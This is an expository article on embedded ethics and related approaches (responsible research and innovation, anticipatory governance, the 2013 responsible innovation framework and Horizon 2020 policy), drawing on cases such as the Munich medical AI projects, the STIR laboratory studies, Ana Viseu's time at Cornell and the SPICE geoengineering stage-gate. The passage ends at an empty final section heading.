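# Embedded ethics, responsible research and innovation, anticipatory governance and value sensitive design

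## What embedded ethics is and which older approaches surround it

Embedded ethics is the practice of making ethicists, and often social scientists, working members of the team that develops a technology, from the first plans to release. The name in this sense dates from 2020, when a group centred on the Technical University of Munich proposed the practice for artificial intelligence (AI). Most projects so far concern medicine. Since the late 1980s, researchers and funders have tried several ways of raising ethical and social questions before a technology reaches the public, among them value sensitive design, anticipatory governance and responsible innovation. The European Union turned similar ideas into research policy as responsible research and innovation (RRI). Scholars disagree about whether embedded ethics is a technique within these older approaches or a separate approach.

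### The dilemma of control

All of these approaches respond to a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, in Collingridge's words, "control has become costly and slow". Nuclear plants, one of his examples, are large and expensive, take years to build and depend on specialised infrastructure, so a country that decides it has made a mistake needs a lot of time and money to correct it.

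Genus and Stirling point out in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers on RRI constantly cite Collingridge's dilemma but seldom engage with his proposals for dealing with it. He relied less on foresight than on making sure mistakes could be corrected, by keeping several technical options open, preferring those with low fixed costs, deciding in small steps and monitoring a technology for as long as people use it.

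An embedded ethicist helps mainly with the first half of the dilemma, by looking for harms while the design is still easy to change. The second half is largely a matter of money and power, and having an ethicist at the weekly meeting does not make a large project easier to stop.

### The Munich proposal

McLennan, Fiske and colleagues (2020), in *An embedded ethics approach for AI development*, set out to bring social and ethical questions into the whole development process "in a deeply integrated, collaborative and interdisciplinary way". They developed the idea for medical AI in a longer article in 2022. By then public bodies and companies had issued dozens of lists of ethical principles for AI, but few developers had been trained to apply them. Ethics committees were little help with design because they usually first see a medical AI system at the clinical trial stage, when much of the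 development is over.

The group's "gold standard" is one or more ethicists with a dedicated place on the team. They need training in ethical analysis, which may come from a degree in ethics or from sociology, anthropology, or science and technology studies (the social study of how research and engineering work). They also need a basic understanding of the technology and the field that will use it. For a medical project, that means knowing roughly how machine learning works and what clinicians do with the results.

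A project that cannot afford this may settle for an ethicist employed elsewhere who joins the team's meetings in person or online. These visits have to be regular and begin at the start. The proposal rejects calling in an ethicist only when developers think they have an ethical problem, since people without ethics training may miss the problem altogether. It calls for the team to agree at the outset on a protocol for how often, where and with whom the exchanges take place, and to review it periodically.

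The group also requires the ethicist to do explicit normative analysis, not just attend. This means arguing about what the team ought to do as well as describing what people think. The group prescribes no ethical theory, but it expects ethicists to name the theoretical position they are reasoning from, justify that choice for the project, and connect each issue with earlier literature on similar issues.

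The authors say that the team must settle at the beginning who makes decisions. The lead developer may keep responsibility for the final decision, or the team may share decisions more evenly. The team should also have a procedure for handling disagreements, but the authors do not supply one. This is the least developed part of the proposal, and it is where problems will arise. The authors recognise this, and mention the heavy investment in healthcare AI, the differences in power that come with it, and the departure from Google of Timnit Gebru, a prominent researcher on AI ethics. They expect that regulation or certification will sometimes be necessary to prevent ethics washing, the use of ethical work to improve a reputation or avoid regulation. They also suggest that teams publish, as far as confidentiality allows, which issues came up, how the ethicist reasoned and what remained in dispute.

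Proponents of embedded ethics acknowledge that it closely resembles responsible research and innovation (RRI) in its aims, but say that they do not seek to govern technology and that they keep ethics separate from making products marketable.

### Where the model came from

The Munich group names two practices it borrowed from. One is ethics advice in hospitals, where an ethicist helps staff think through a hard case, such as whether to end life-sustaining treatment. *Real‐time ethics engagement in biomedical research*, an article from 2020, calls the on-call form of this service the "beeper ethicist". The group adopted the advice but not the on-call arrangement. The option of leaving the final decision with the lead developer also comes from the clinic.

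The other is research on the ethical, legal and social aspects of science, known as ELSA in Europe and as ELSI in the United States, where the "I" stands for "implications". It took shape in the late 1980s around the Human Genome Project, the international effort to sequence human DNA. Some ELSI scholars ran their own studies alongside the science, some advised as consultants, and some worked inside the laboratories. Embedded ethics continues this last practice, which existed well before it was named in Munich.

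Jeantine Lunshof, a philosopher who also trained as a nurse, is the paper's example of embedded ethics working. She began collaborating with the Harvard geneticist George Church in 2006 and formally joined Harvard's Wyss Institute for Biologically Inspired Engineering in 2019. She attends lab meetings, helps draft research protocols and co-authors scientific papers. Church's Personal Genome Project aimed to publish the genomes and medical records of 100,000 volunteers. The Wyss Institute's *Jeantine Lunshof* credits her with the project's "open consent" model, under which volunteers join knowing that nobody can promise them anonymity.

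Lunshof calls her practice collaborative ethics. She and Julia Rijssenbeek published a four-step version of it. Boettner's *A model of Collaborative Ethics to guide translational research* illustrates this version with "biobots", tiny computer-designed organisms that researchers build from animal or human cells.

1. Conceptual analysis starts when the idea is new and asks what the thing is: an organism, a robot or a machine?
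2. Normative analysis asks whether the work raises an ethical concern at all. If it does not, the ethical part can end there.
3. Applied ethics takes up practical questions such as consent, the use of animals, or whether to publish a finding that others could misuse.
4. In the last step ethicists and scientists work with business and technology-transfer staff on regulation and law.

In the Wyss Institute's *Jeantine Lunshof on Collaborative Ethics*, Lunshof explains that she is not part of a review board: "I may give advice, but final decisions are ultimately up to them." She also says that she studies the scientific work, not the people doing it. These accounts come mostly from the institute's own publicity. They show that a laboratory can keep a philosopher on for many years and find her useful, but they give little idea of how often her advice changed an experiment or what happened when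 a scientist rejected it.

### Two other uses of the name

In universities, "embedded ethics" often means teaching. Harvard's Embedded EthiCS programme brings philosophers into computer science courses. *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025) describes assignments in which students write an algorithm and examine it for bias, privacy and fairness; Stanford and Toronto run similar modules. The Munich group welcomes such courses but doubts that they can turn most developers into competent ethicists, so it has trained ethicists work with developers.

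The phrase can also mean programming ethical principles into a machine so that its software takes moral considerations into account. This is easily confused with embedding an ethicist in a development team, because a project can do both. In the Munich project METHAD, an ethicist worked with two software engineers and a doctor to develop an algorithm to advise on moral dilemmas that recur in hospitals.

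### What the Munich researchers do

METHAD is one of seven health projects that the Munich researchers have carried out since 2019. The others cover diagnostic AI for skin disease and radiology, genetic risk scores, neurotechnology, biomarkers for eczema and psoriasis, robots for elderly care, and the ethics of AI in medical imaging. During this work, the group renamed its approach "embedded ethics and social science". *Putting embedded ethics and social science into practice* (Breuer, Witz and colleagues, 2024) calls the new name more accurate because the social science matters as much as the ethics. *Embedded Ethics in Practice* (Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2025) draws a toolbox of nine methods from the seven projects. Most are standard social science methods, reflecting the change of name, and several treat the engineers themselves as objects of study, which Lunshof avoids.

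| Method | What the embedded researcher does | Use or result in the Munich projects |
|---|---|---|
| Literature review | Collects earlier ethical and social research on the topic | Reviews in dermatology journals on AI and on biomarkers |
| Stakeholder analysis | Maps who takes part, who feels the effects and who has an interest | An early picture of likely friction |
| Ethnography | Observes colleagues at work and keeps field notes | Showed that trials of brain implants need exit plans |
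| Peer-to-peer interviews | Asks colleagues about their careers, routines and purposes | Brought out values that researchers took for granted |
| Focus groups | Moderates discussions with outsiders, often around a scenario | Nursing students proposed set-ups for a care robot that its developers had not considered |
| Interviews with affected groups and outside stakeholders | Questions patient representatives, industry staff and others | Fed into policy recommendations on biomarkers |
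| Bias analysis | Checks whom the data represent and which variables are missing | Found unequal performance in chest X-ray models |
| Workshops | Brings findings back to the team for joint problem-solving | Shaped the published limitations of a skin-lesion model |
| Interdisciplinary publication | Writes papers with engineers and doctors | Design requirements for a robot's data recorder |

The bias analysis of the chest X-ray models gave the most concrete finding. The researchers tested the models, which flag unusual scans, across sex, race and age, separately and in combination. The gap in performance between men and women was wider among old patients than among young ones, and old women fared particularly badly. Testing by sex alone would have understated the problem. For METHAD, the team looked for relevant facts that the software had no way to receive. A system that judges a treatment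 only by the years of life it adds will make mistakes, so the team also had METHAD take in estimates of quality of life after treatment.

METHAD is the clearest case in the article of ethical work changing the software. More often the result was a publication, a recommendation or better documentation. The skin-lesion model, for example, came with a "model card", a short sheet on its intended use and limits that later developers can consult. But the researchers are describing their own projects, and they don't compare them with similar projects that had no ethicist. Breuer and colleagues concede that the wider literature on this kind of collaboration contains little about practical changes in the science. It does contain many complaints from embedded researchers. Some met engineers with no interest in ethics, and others ended up in a service role, producing deliverables for grants.

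Willem and colleagues recommend at least one full-time post for the whole project, but they admit that many projects, especially in poorer countries, cannot pay for it. In those cases, they suggest embedding someone for selected phases only. They also warn that technical colleagues often mistakenly hope the embedded researcher will take over an external ethics board's job of judging their research ethics.

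### Since 2025

On 20 June 2025, Northeastern University in Boston held a workshop called "Who Are Embedded Ethicists?" on the roles, training and practices of embedded ethicists. *Collaborative, Customized, and Integrated AI Ethics* (Tigard, 2025) draws on the workshop and is aimed at companies. Tigard, a co-author of the Munich toolbox, recalls telling developers, "We're not here to police you – we just want to help." He promises firms a competitive advantage and products that customers are more likely to adopt, which is in tension with the Munich group's earlier wish to keep ethics and marketability apart.

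New projects kept appearing in 2026. *Implications for Care Relationships in Technology-Supported Stroke Rehabilitation* reports interviews that ethicists conducted while engineers in Munich were still building the prototype of PhysioMio, a wearable sensor for stroke patients. The practice has also moved beyond medicine. *Imagining an ethics for synthetic biology* describes a research consortium that set out to include ethics from the start and did not find it easy. In the focus groups behind *Ethical Knowledge, Challenges, and Institutional Strategies Among Medical AI Developers and Researchers*, the developers themselves suggested adding bioethicists to research teams.

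Evidence that embedded ethics has an effect is still weak. *From Embedded Ethics to Explainable AI*, a case study of decision-support software for German intensive care units, reports greater awareness of ethical issues within the team, a modest result that is hard to measure. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Cano Abadía and Goisauf (2026) argue for embedding after 13 interviews with developers, clinicians and patient representatives connected to a European cancer-imaging project. They say they are not trying to prove that embedded ethics is the only solution.

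The sharpest recent criticism of embedded ethics, *A Novel Pathway for Integrating Ethics into Digital Technology Design* (Moerenhout, Hunter and Ballantyne, 2026), raises three problems. First, nobody has settled who should pay embedded ethicists, and one paid by the developer has a conflict of interest. Second, a company can ignore its ethicist and still call the product ethical because an ethicist was involved. Third, the Munich toolbox's methods for consulting future users are optional, so ethicist and engineer may agree on a device that its users reject. Many emergency pendants for older people, for example, end up in drawers because wearing one marks the wearer as frail. As a partial remedy for the first two problems, Moerenhout and colleagues propose paying ethicists through a grant or central body, or giving them a contract that lets them publish their findings.

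### The older approaches by date

- Late 1980s: ELSI research began with the Human Genome Project, as funded study of the ethical, legal and social implications of a science.
- 1990s: Batya Friedman and colleagues in the United States developed value sensitive design (VSD), a method for taking account of human values when designing a technology, through conceptual, empirical and technical investigations.
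- 2000s: Researchers at Arizona State University developed anticipatory governance, which aims to build society's capacity to manage a new technology while people can still change it, through foresight, public engagement and the integration of social scientists into laboratories.
- 2013: Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten published a framework for responsible innovation with four dimensions: anticipation, reflexivity (examining one's own assumptions and limits of knowledge), inclusion and responsiveness.
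- 2014 to 2020: The European Union made RRI a theme running through Horizon 2020, its research funding programme for those years.

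## Anticipatory governance and the 2013 framework: the ethicist as one part of governing innovation

People outside the development team make many of the decisions that shape a technology. Governments choose which fields to fund, patent holders decide who may use an invention, regulators set conditions for sale, and the public may not want the product. An ethicist inside one team can raise these matters but cannot settle them. This is the best argument for treating embedded ethics as one component of a larger system. Anticipatory governance, developed at Arizona State University, and the 2013 British framework for responsible innovation both describe such a system, and both include ethicists or social scientists in the laboratory as one part of it.

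### Foresight, engagement and integration

The American programme grew out of the 21st Century Nanotechnology R&D Act, which Congress passed in 2003 to support research on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a metre. In *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies*, Guston (2010) picks out four provisions of the act that concern society. The act established a research programme on the societal aspects of nanotechnology and required large federally funded nanotechnology centres to address societal implications. It also called for regular public input into decisions and for the integration of societal concerns into nanotechnology research, but did not define integration.

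The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal research funder, first planned to spend about $13 million on a single Center for Nanotechnology in Society. It instead funded two for 2005 to 2010, giving $6.2 million to Arizona State and $5 million to the University of California, Santa Barbara. Arizona State, where Guston worked, dropped two of its four planned research themes to fit the smaller budget, including one on environmental health and safety.

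The centre adopted anticipatory governance as its guiding idea. Guston uses "governance" to mean much more than what governments do. He includes licences, liability rules, patents, treaties, standards, codes of conduct, education and protest, as options between going ahead with a technology and banning it. He also calls the laboratory "an important locus of governance", which matters for the dispute with the Munich group below.

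Guston distinguishes foresight from prediction. The centre's researchers wrote several plausible futures for people to debate, instead of choosing the most likely one and preparing for it. For the NanoFutures project, they wrote short scenes about human enhancement based on the scientific literature, and nanotechnology researchers checked the scenes for technical mistakes. The centre also held scenario workshops with working laboratories. One laboratory was designing a tabletop device to scan blood, urine or saliva for signs of disease before symptoms appear. The workshop led its researchers to change the focus of their work.

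The philosopher Alfred Nordmann distrusts this kind of exercise. In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, he takes anticipatory governance to be a kind of preparedness that rests on knowledge of what may come. Urueña (2022), in *Responsibility through Anticipation?*, sets out Nordmann's objections: talk about the future can make one imagined outcome look inevitable, distract people from the present, and give them an illusion of control. Urueña agrees that these dangers are real if anticipation means what Nordmann says it means, but argues that it need not, because people can also use imagined futures to examine the assumptions and promises behind a technology today. This answers Nordmann on the purpose of scenarios, but it does not guarantee that readers will treat a vivid scenario as one possibility among many. Guston's centre found that nobody had properly worked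 out what makes a scenario plausible, and in November 2009 it held an international workshop on the question.

Engagement means involving the public. In spring 2008 the centre ran a National Citizens' Technology Forum on nanotechnology and human enhancement in six places across the United States. It was modelled on the Danish consensus conference, in which lay people deliberate on a technical subject. Guston considers the forum proof that ordinary citizens can make discerning judgments about an emerging technology. He also asks who would run such a forum to influence policy directly, since the centre's job was to demonstrate the method and no public body had committed to act on the results.

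Integration means close collaboration between social scientists or humanists and the people doing the technical research. Embedded ethics fits best here, if it fits the scheme at all. Barben, Fisher and colleagues (2008), in *Anticipatory Governance of Nanotechnology*, argue that foresight, engagement and integration must be built together, and Guston gives practical reasons to agree. Citizens need descriptions of possible futures to deliberate about, and scientists and social scientists have to work together to write them. A social scientist in a laboratory also needs to know what the public values, because otherwise they can draw only on the laboratory's values and their own.

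That last point is serious for embedded ethics, because the Munich toolbox makes consulting affected people optional. In anticipatory governance, at least in principle, someone other than the ethicist is already running the citizens' forum. But anticipatory governance costs far more than a single ethicist on a project grant. Guston says that the three activities together need large, long-term funding, and when he wrote in 2010, the NSF programme that paid for his centre was due to end.

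Guston's later article, *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014), takes up three further criticisms: that nanotechnology is too vague to govern, that the public knows almost nothing about it, and that scholars who work this closely with scientists become complicit in the scientists' overconfidence. Guston replies that anticipatory governance may not solve the problem of governing technology, but it gives people left out of earlier discussions a chance to offer their own visions of the future. The complicity criticism applies just as much to an ethicist on a development team.

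### Twenty laboratory studies

The centre's main integration project was Socio-Technical Integration Research (STIR). It coordinated twenty laboratory studies in North America, Western Europe and East Asia, and trained ten doctoral students to carry them out. Like traditional laboratory ethnographers, the students watched scientists and explained what they did, but they were also supposed to intervene.

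Their method came from "midstream modulation", which Erik Fisher and two co-authors had proposed in 2006. "Midstream" is the stage after funders have decided what to support and before regulators and buyers see a finished product. Researchers at this stage make many small decisions about materials, equipment and procedure. The visiting scholar picks a decision a researcher is facing, and together they discuss the problem or opportunity, the relevant considerations, the alternatives and the possible outcomes of each. They repeat this regularly over weeks. At first the researcher only describes decisions that social factors already influence. With practice they may start to notice those influences, and may then change a decision because of them.

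A STIR scholar mostly asks questions and leaves the researcher to find the answers, whereas the Munich group expects its ethicist to argue for a position and name the theory behind it. Questions are easier for a busy engineer to accept, but they work only if the engineer already holds some value that they can bring out.

Guston reports that in these studies scientists typically became more aware of their own assumptions, laboratory practices changed, and contact continued after the study ended. He does not say how many of the twenty laboratories changed their practice or how large the changes were. In a related teaching project, a team met a laboratory group five times over a semester and let the group choose the ethical topics. The group mostly discussed the treatment of its research animals, mainly primates, so scientists' ethical concerns may differ from those a funder had in mind. Early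 evaluations suggested some shift in outlook.

Breuer and colleagues concede that documented effects are rare elsewhere too. They mention the Human Brain Project, a large European neuroscience project, where researchers in the Ethics and Society Programme had trouble finding ways to influence the project's direction. So the STIR findings show that a willing scientist may rethink a decision when asked good questions, but they are much weaker evidence that this changes the direction a technology takes.

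### Ana Viseu at Cornell

Ana Viseu had a far less encouraging experience as the in-house social scientist at the Cornell NanoScale Facility from 2004 to 2007. The facility, which then led a national network of nanotechnology laboratories, had about 30 full-time staff and in effect rented its cleanroom and expertise to outside researchers. In *Caring for nanotechnology?*, Viseu (2015) concludes that this way of integrating social scientists is "designed to fail".

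The staff were friendly enough. They introduced her as the "ethics coordinator", although she was not an ethicist. The director was pleased when she spent nights in the cleanroom learning to make nanoscale structures, and he planned to list her visits as outreach in the annual report. But when she and a colleague sent undergraduates two readings on the social side of laboratory work, he came to her desk to complain. He compared the readings to mathematics classes that taught the language of mathematics instead of that two plus two equals four.

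One episode is relevant to what an embedded ethicist could do. The staff were planning training videos to prevent accidents with the equipment, and Viseu suggested asking its users what they found difficult. After a silence, a colleague said there were many problems with that, and the manager offered to consult users who were "accommodating". These were probably the wrong people to ask, since the videos were for users who were having trouble. The staff did not take up her suggestion, even though it was easy to carry out and concerned safety.

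The work that counted was an online database of publications on social and ethical issues. Viseu objected that other groups were already building better ones, but the facility would not give it up because its size was easy to report to the NSF. Berube (2018) similarly complains that social scientists are sometimes added to large science grants as "window dressing". In *Questioning interdisciplinarity*, Doubleday and Viseu note that policymakers treated such collaboration as unproblematic while little had been written about how it worked in practice.

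Viseu told her colleagues that she did not mean to make normative judgments about nanotechnology. She wanted to study how the facility worked, while its director wanted a list of ethical issues. An embedded ethicist on the Munich model would have been readier to supply that list, and agreeing on the role at the outset might have prevented some of the friction. But Viseu would still have been a lone junior researcher on the facility's payroll. She also says that other integrated researchers told her similar stories, and that most such failures are never published. If she is right, the published record makes embedding look more successful than it is.

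Viseu wants teams of social scientists instead of one or two individuals. These teams would have funding that the host laboratory does not control, define their own work and be evaluated by their peers. Moerenhout and colleagues' 2026 proposal to pay ethicists through a grant or central body is close to what Viseu asked for eleven years earlier. She would also return to something like the funding structure of the Human Genome Project's ELSI programme, which awarded its own grants. That programme was not fully independent either, but she credits it with funding important critical scholarship.

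### The four dimensions

*Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, 2013) presents the British framework, written for the UK Research Councils, the public bodies that fund most academic science in Britain, and for the scientists they support. The framework has four dimensions that are meant to work together, and the article lists techniques for each.

| Dimension | What it requires | Some of the techniques listed |
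|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | Asking "what if?" about possible consequences, including unlikely ones | Foresight, scenarios, technology assessment |
| Reflexivity | Examining one's assumptions and commitments, as an institution as well as a person | Embedded social scientists and ethicists, codes of conduct |
| Inclusion | Bringing in the public and other outsiders | Citizens' juries, consensus conferences, focus groups |
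| Responsiveness | Changing direction in the light of what the other three turn up | Stage-gates, regulation, standards, value sensitive design |

The framework therefore lists embedded ethicists as one technique for one dimension, reflexivity. It lists value sensitive design under responsiveness, because that method is a way of changing the product. The division is a little artificial. The ethicist on METHAD, the Munich project on hospital dilemmas, helped alter what the software took into account, which counts as responsiveness. Still, the distinction is fair, because an ethicist can get a team to reflect without anything changing afterwards.

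Much of the framework comes from Guston's centre in Arizona. Anticipation corresponds to the centre's foresight, inclusion to its engagement, and reflexivity to one of the two capacities it aimed to build in society. Urueña notes that the British authors openly acknowledge this debt. He traces the idea further back, to technology assessment, which began in the 1960s as expert forecasting for policymakers. Dutch researchers moved assessment into the design process in the 1980s, and in the early 2000s Guston and Daniel Sarewitz proposed carrying it out within the research itself. By this account, placing social scientists in laboratories was part of a larger programme for managing technology well before 2020.

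The two groups also wrote a book chapter together, *A Framework for Responsible Innovation* (Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues, 2013), to which Guston and Fisher contributed. The chapter came out two months before the article and calls the four dimensions anticipatory, reflective, deliberative and responsive.

Responsiveness is the main British addition. The Arizona definition also includes acting on what people learn, but Guston's centre could only demonstrate methods, while a research council can withhold money. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten had just seen one do so when they wrote the 2013 framework.

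### SPICE: a balloon, a hose and a stage-gate

SPICE, short for Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering, was a British research project on whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, as the particles from large volcanic eruptions do. Most of it was laboratory work and computer modelling, but it also included a planned outdoor test, in which the team would pump water through a hose about a kilometre long, held up by a balloon. The water was harmless, but people worried that the test was a first step towards deliberately altering the climate.

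The research councils required the test to pass a stage-gate, a point at which a project must meet set criteria before it may continue. An independent panel chaired by Macnaghten judged the test against five criteria in June 2011.

| What the team had to show | Panel's judgment |
|---|---|
| It had identified the risks, was managing them, and they were acceptable | Passed |
| The test complied with the relevant regulations | Passed |
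| It could communicate the nature and purpose of the project clearly | More work needed |
| It had described possible applications and impacts, and had ways of reviewing them | More work needed |
| It had ways of finding out what the public and stakeholders thought | More work needed |

A conventional safety review would have stopped after the first two criteria and approved the balloon test. Because of the other three, the councils postponed the test while the team did more work. During the delay, a conflict over intellectual property intensified. Two people connected with the project had applied for a patent on technology for delivering particles to the stratosphere, which raised the possibility of private gain from something that could affect everyone on earth. In May 2012 the team cancelled the test. Its leader, Matthew Watson, cited the patent and the lack of rules for geoengineering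 experiments. The rest of the research continued.

Stilgoe and colleagues say they used SPICE to develop the four dimensions as well as to apply them, so it is a poor independent test of the framework. Their account is also partly an insider's, because Macnaghten was the chair. The criteria were drawn up only after the councils had funded the project and the team had planned the balloon, and none of the five explicitly covered patents.

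Even so, the stage-gate made scientists deal with questions about purpose and public opinion, because their experiment could not proceed until they had. Viseu never managed this at Cornell. The panel delayed the test but did not cancel it, and the team changed its mind during the delay, though the patent might have stopped the test anyway.

### Does an embedded ethicist govern?

In its 2022 article on medical AI, the Munich group claims that embedded ethics, unlike RRI, does not seek to govern technology. The group reads RRI as largely a matter of policy, and cites the 2013 framework on improving anticipation and institutional reflexivity "in governance". It says its own model "eschews efforts at governing technological development" because open dialogue and real collaboration depend on avoiding such efforts.

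As Guston uses the word, governance also happens in the laboratory, so an ethicist who persuades engineers to test a model on old women as well as on women in general is taking part in governance. The Munich researchers have since come close to saying the same. Breuer and colleagues list embedded ethics and social science alongside STIR among approaches committed to governing science and technology "from within", and offer it as a complement to governing AI by abstract principles.

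A narrower version of the claim still holds. An embedded ethicist does not approve projects, write regulations or control the budget, while a stage-gate panel has at least some influence over approval and budgets. But this does not distinguish embedded ethics from the older approaches, because STIR scholars have no such powers either, and STIR is part of anticipatory governance. The difference in formal power is between laboratory work and funding decisions.

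It is still unclear whether giving up power makes people talk more freely in practice. Jeantine Lunshof's long collaboration at Harvard suggests that it can, since she only advises and the scientists have kept her on. Viseu had no power either, but this did not earn her trust. Scientists may fear what a colleague will publish as much as how she will vote. After Viseu gave a talk that drew on her observations of the facility, the director told a staff meeting that she was writing everything down and that people should be careful what they said.

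Without a stage-gate or a funder's support, an ethicist can change what a team controls and is willing to change, such as the data it tests, the inputs to its software, the warnings it publishes and sometimes the focus of its research. On SPICE, an ethicist present from the first planning meeting might have asked about patents a year or more before they became a crisis. But if the team had ignored the question, the ethicist could have done little except resign or go public, and confidentiality rules might have prevented going public. The councils could delay the test, but they became involved late and saw only what the team showed them.

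Funders could combine embedded ethics with stage-gate review by requiring that an ethicist's unresolved objections go to the stage-gate panel. That would give the objections some influence on the panel's decision, but it would also give developers a reason to be careful about what they say in front of the ethicist, which the Munich group wants to avoid.

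## Horizon 2020: responsibility as funding policy, and the dispute over market acceptance

The British research councils could delay the SPICE balloon test because they were funding it. The European Commission, the European Union's executive, had similar power on a much larger scale, with nearly €80 billion to distribute under Horizon 2020. It declared RRI a theme of the whole programme but rarely made funding conditional on it.

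*An unfinished journey* (Owen, von Schomberg and Macnaghten, 2021) traces the policy to the years around 2000, when mad cow disease, dioxins in poultry and genetically modified (GM) crops had damaged public trust in science and in European institutions. The Commission wanted people to accept new technologies, which it considered essential to Europe's competitiveness. It also thought that earlier reflection would improve research and that citizens had a right to be involved. In May 2011 it invited delegates to a two-day workshop in Brussels on "responsible research and innovation". Few had heard the phrase, and the official who opened the meeting asked them to help define it.

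### Von Schomberg's definition

The definition of RRI most people cite comes from *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation*, by René von Schomberg (2013), a philosopher on the Commission's staff writing in a personal capacity. He describes RRI as an open process in which innovators and the rest of society respond to one another. Together they consider whether an innovation and its marketable products are ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. The aim is to give science and technology a proper place in society.

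He defines all three tests in terms of European law. An ethically acceptable product complies with the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, including the right to privacy, and with EU safety levels. A sustainable product contributes to the EU's goal of sustainable development. A socially desirable product serves more specific aims in the Treaty on European Union, such as quality of life and equality between women and men.

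Von Schomberg complains that nobody is responsible for asking whether a new technology is worth having. Regulators check products for safety, quality and efficacy, and the market determines what counts as an improvement. Governments justify research spending by the jobs and growth it may bring, whatever the technology turns out to be. He wants public money to steer research towards good outcomes, which he defines using the EU treaties because member states have already agreed to them democratically, and no philosophical account of the good life would get that much agreement.

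The 2013 British framework contains no such list of ends. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten define responsible innovation as people sharing responsibility now for where science and innovation will lead. Their four dimensions describe how to make decisions, and the people involved work out what to aim for.

Von Schomberg's approach gives funders a standard to hold applicants to. But the treaty goals include a highly competitive economy as well as environmental protection and social justice, and they don't settle what to do when these conflict. In one of his own examples, public swimming pools may use biometric checks at the door in the Netherlands but not in France, although both countries have signed the same treaties. He concludes that the acceptable limit on privacy is a political question for public debate, so in hard cases he needs much the same deliberation as the British authors.

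### Six keys

The European Commission did not build its policy on either scheme. Its leaflet *Responsible Research and Innovation* (2012) sets out six "keys", which the last column of the table compares with the 2013 dimensions.

| Key | What the Commission wanted | Nearest of the four dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | Researchers, industry, policymakers and civil society taking part jointly | Inclusion |
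| Gender equality | More women in research, and attention to gender in its content | None, though it bears on inclusion |
| Science education | Better-equipped future researchers and more interest among children | None |
| Open access | Free online access to the results of publicly funded research | None |
| Ethics | Respect for fundamental rights and the highest ethical standards | Reflexivity, in part |
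| Governance | Policymakers preventing harmful developments and combining the other five keys | Responsiveness, in part |

Anticipation is missing altogether. A project could publish its papers free of charge, hire equal numbers of men and women, visit schools and pass its ethics review without anyone asking what the technology was for or who it might harm. These measures are worthwhile, but they hardly affect the direction of the research.

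According to Owen and colleagues, the Commission chose these keys because they matched the headings of its existing Science in Society programme, which gave the programme and its staff some continuity. Officials later dropped governance because it was too hard to put into a work programme, which left five keys. Before Horizon 2020 began, the Commission had considered four options for RRI, ranging from no change to a legally binding initiative. It chose the second mildest, "improved business as usual".

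The keys did have a practical advantage, since researchers could understand them and officials could count them. The Commission conceded in a Horizon 2020 call, published on its research database CORDIS, that the definition of RRI was "rather too open" to apply directly.

In 2014 the Commission appointed an expert group to propose indicators for RRI. Its report, *Indicators for promoting and monitoring Responsible Research and Innovation* (Strand, Spaapen and colleagues, 2015), followed von Schomberg's definition, added sustainability and social justice to the six keys, and offered about 100 indicators. The group advised each network of researchers and stakeholders to choose its own indicators, and warned against picking figures because they were easy to collect. Under ethics, they thought the acceptability and relevance of research results to society were most worth monitoring, ahead of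 plagiarism or the protection of research subjects. Owen and colleagues report that monitoring nevertheless settled on the five keys and made people even more inclined to treat them as the whole of RRI.

### The money and the Rome Declaration

Horizon 2020 had a programme for this work, Science with and for Society. Its budget was €462.2 million, about 0.6 per cent of the total, according to the European Parliament's summary. Industrial leadership received €17 billion, nearly 37 times as much. By 2020 the smaller programme was on course to fund about 150 RRI projects. RRI was also a "cross-cutting issue", meaning that the rest of Horizon 2020 was supposed to take it up.

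The *Rome Declaration on Responsible Research and Innovation in Europe*, which participants at a conference in Rome approved in November 2014, describes RRI as a continuing effort to align research with society's values, needs and expectations. It calls on European institutions to build RRI into their research programmes. The declaration combines the two strands of the policy: it refers to the EU's founding principles, such as human dignity, democracy and the rule of law, much as von Schomberg does, and it lists the six keys in a footnote. Because it was a conference statement, it did not bind research funders.

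### How far the policy reached

Novitzky, Bernstein and colleagues (2020), in *Improve Alignment Of Research Policy And Societal Values*, ran the largest check of whether the cross-cutting part worked. They divided Horizon 2020 into 19 subthemes and studied each in three ways. They read the official documents, from broad strategy down to proposal evaluation forms. They interviewed 257 people from seven stakeholder groups. They also searched the stated objectives of all 13,644 projects in the Commission's database for 10 to 12 keywords per key.

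RRI was prominent in the strategy documents, less prominent in the calls for proposals, and largely absent from the criteria for evaluating them. Many interviewees knew the term only superficially. An earlier survey of more than 3,100 researchers with Horizon 2020 grants found that the vast majority were unfamiliar with the concept. Novitzky and colleagues count €1.88 billion spent on more than 1,100 projects related to some dimension of RRI. This category is much broader than the Science with and for Society budget and includes projects that addressed only one RRI key.

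Keyword counts are a limited measure, because a team may consult patients without using the word "engagement", or use the word and consult nobody. Novitzky and colleagues point out that researchers who have never heard of RRI may still behave responsibly. The programme was also still running when the study was done. But the finding about evaluation criteria doesn't depend on keyword counts, and it explains much of the rest, because applicants write proposals to win points and RRI seldom earned any. Most Horizon 2020 projects faced nothing comparable to the panel that SPICE had to satisfy about public opinion before its balloon could fly.

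Owen and colleagues reach a similar verdict in their retrospective. Although all three helped to create RRI, they conclude that the Commission lost the more ambitious vision. They also blame changes of staff. Von Schomberg left the department responsible in 2012, and in 2015 a new research commissioner, Carlos Moedas, arrived with different priorities. They think the community of researchers that the funding brought together has lasted best.

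### Beside the research or inside it

Von Schomberg's vision of RRI had already included embedding social scientists and ethicists in teams of natural scientists. He lists midstream modulation, the method behind the STIR laboratory studies, as one way to carry out that vision. In computing, however, the Commission mostly funded what Owen and colleagues call "sister projects", which accompanied the main research from outside. They judge that these projects did not create a self-sustaining culture of RRI.

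The EU funded the Human Brain Project for ten years from 2013. The project's Ethics and Society Programme used some of that money to pay for philosophers and social scientists inside a large scientific consortium. They started early and stayed for a long time, as the Munich group asks. They had trouble influencing the project, probably in large part because of its size. A consortium that large makes its main commitments in its founding proposal, and a researcher who joins one part of it has little influence over the others. An ethicist on a team of ten, like the one on METHAD, has a much better chance of changing the product.

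### What Horizon Europe kept

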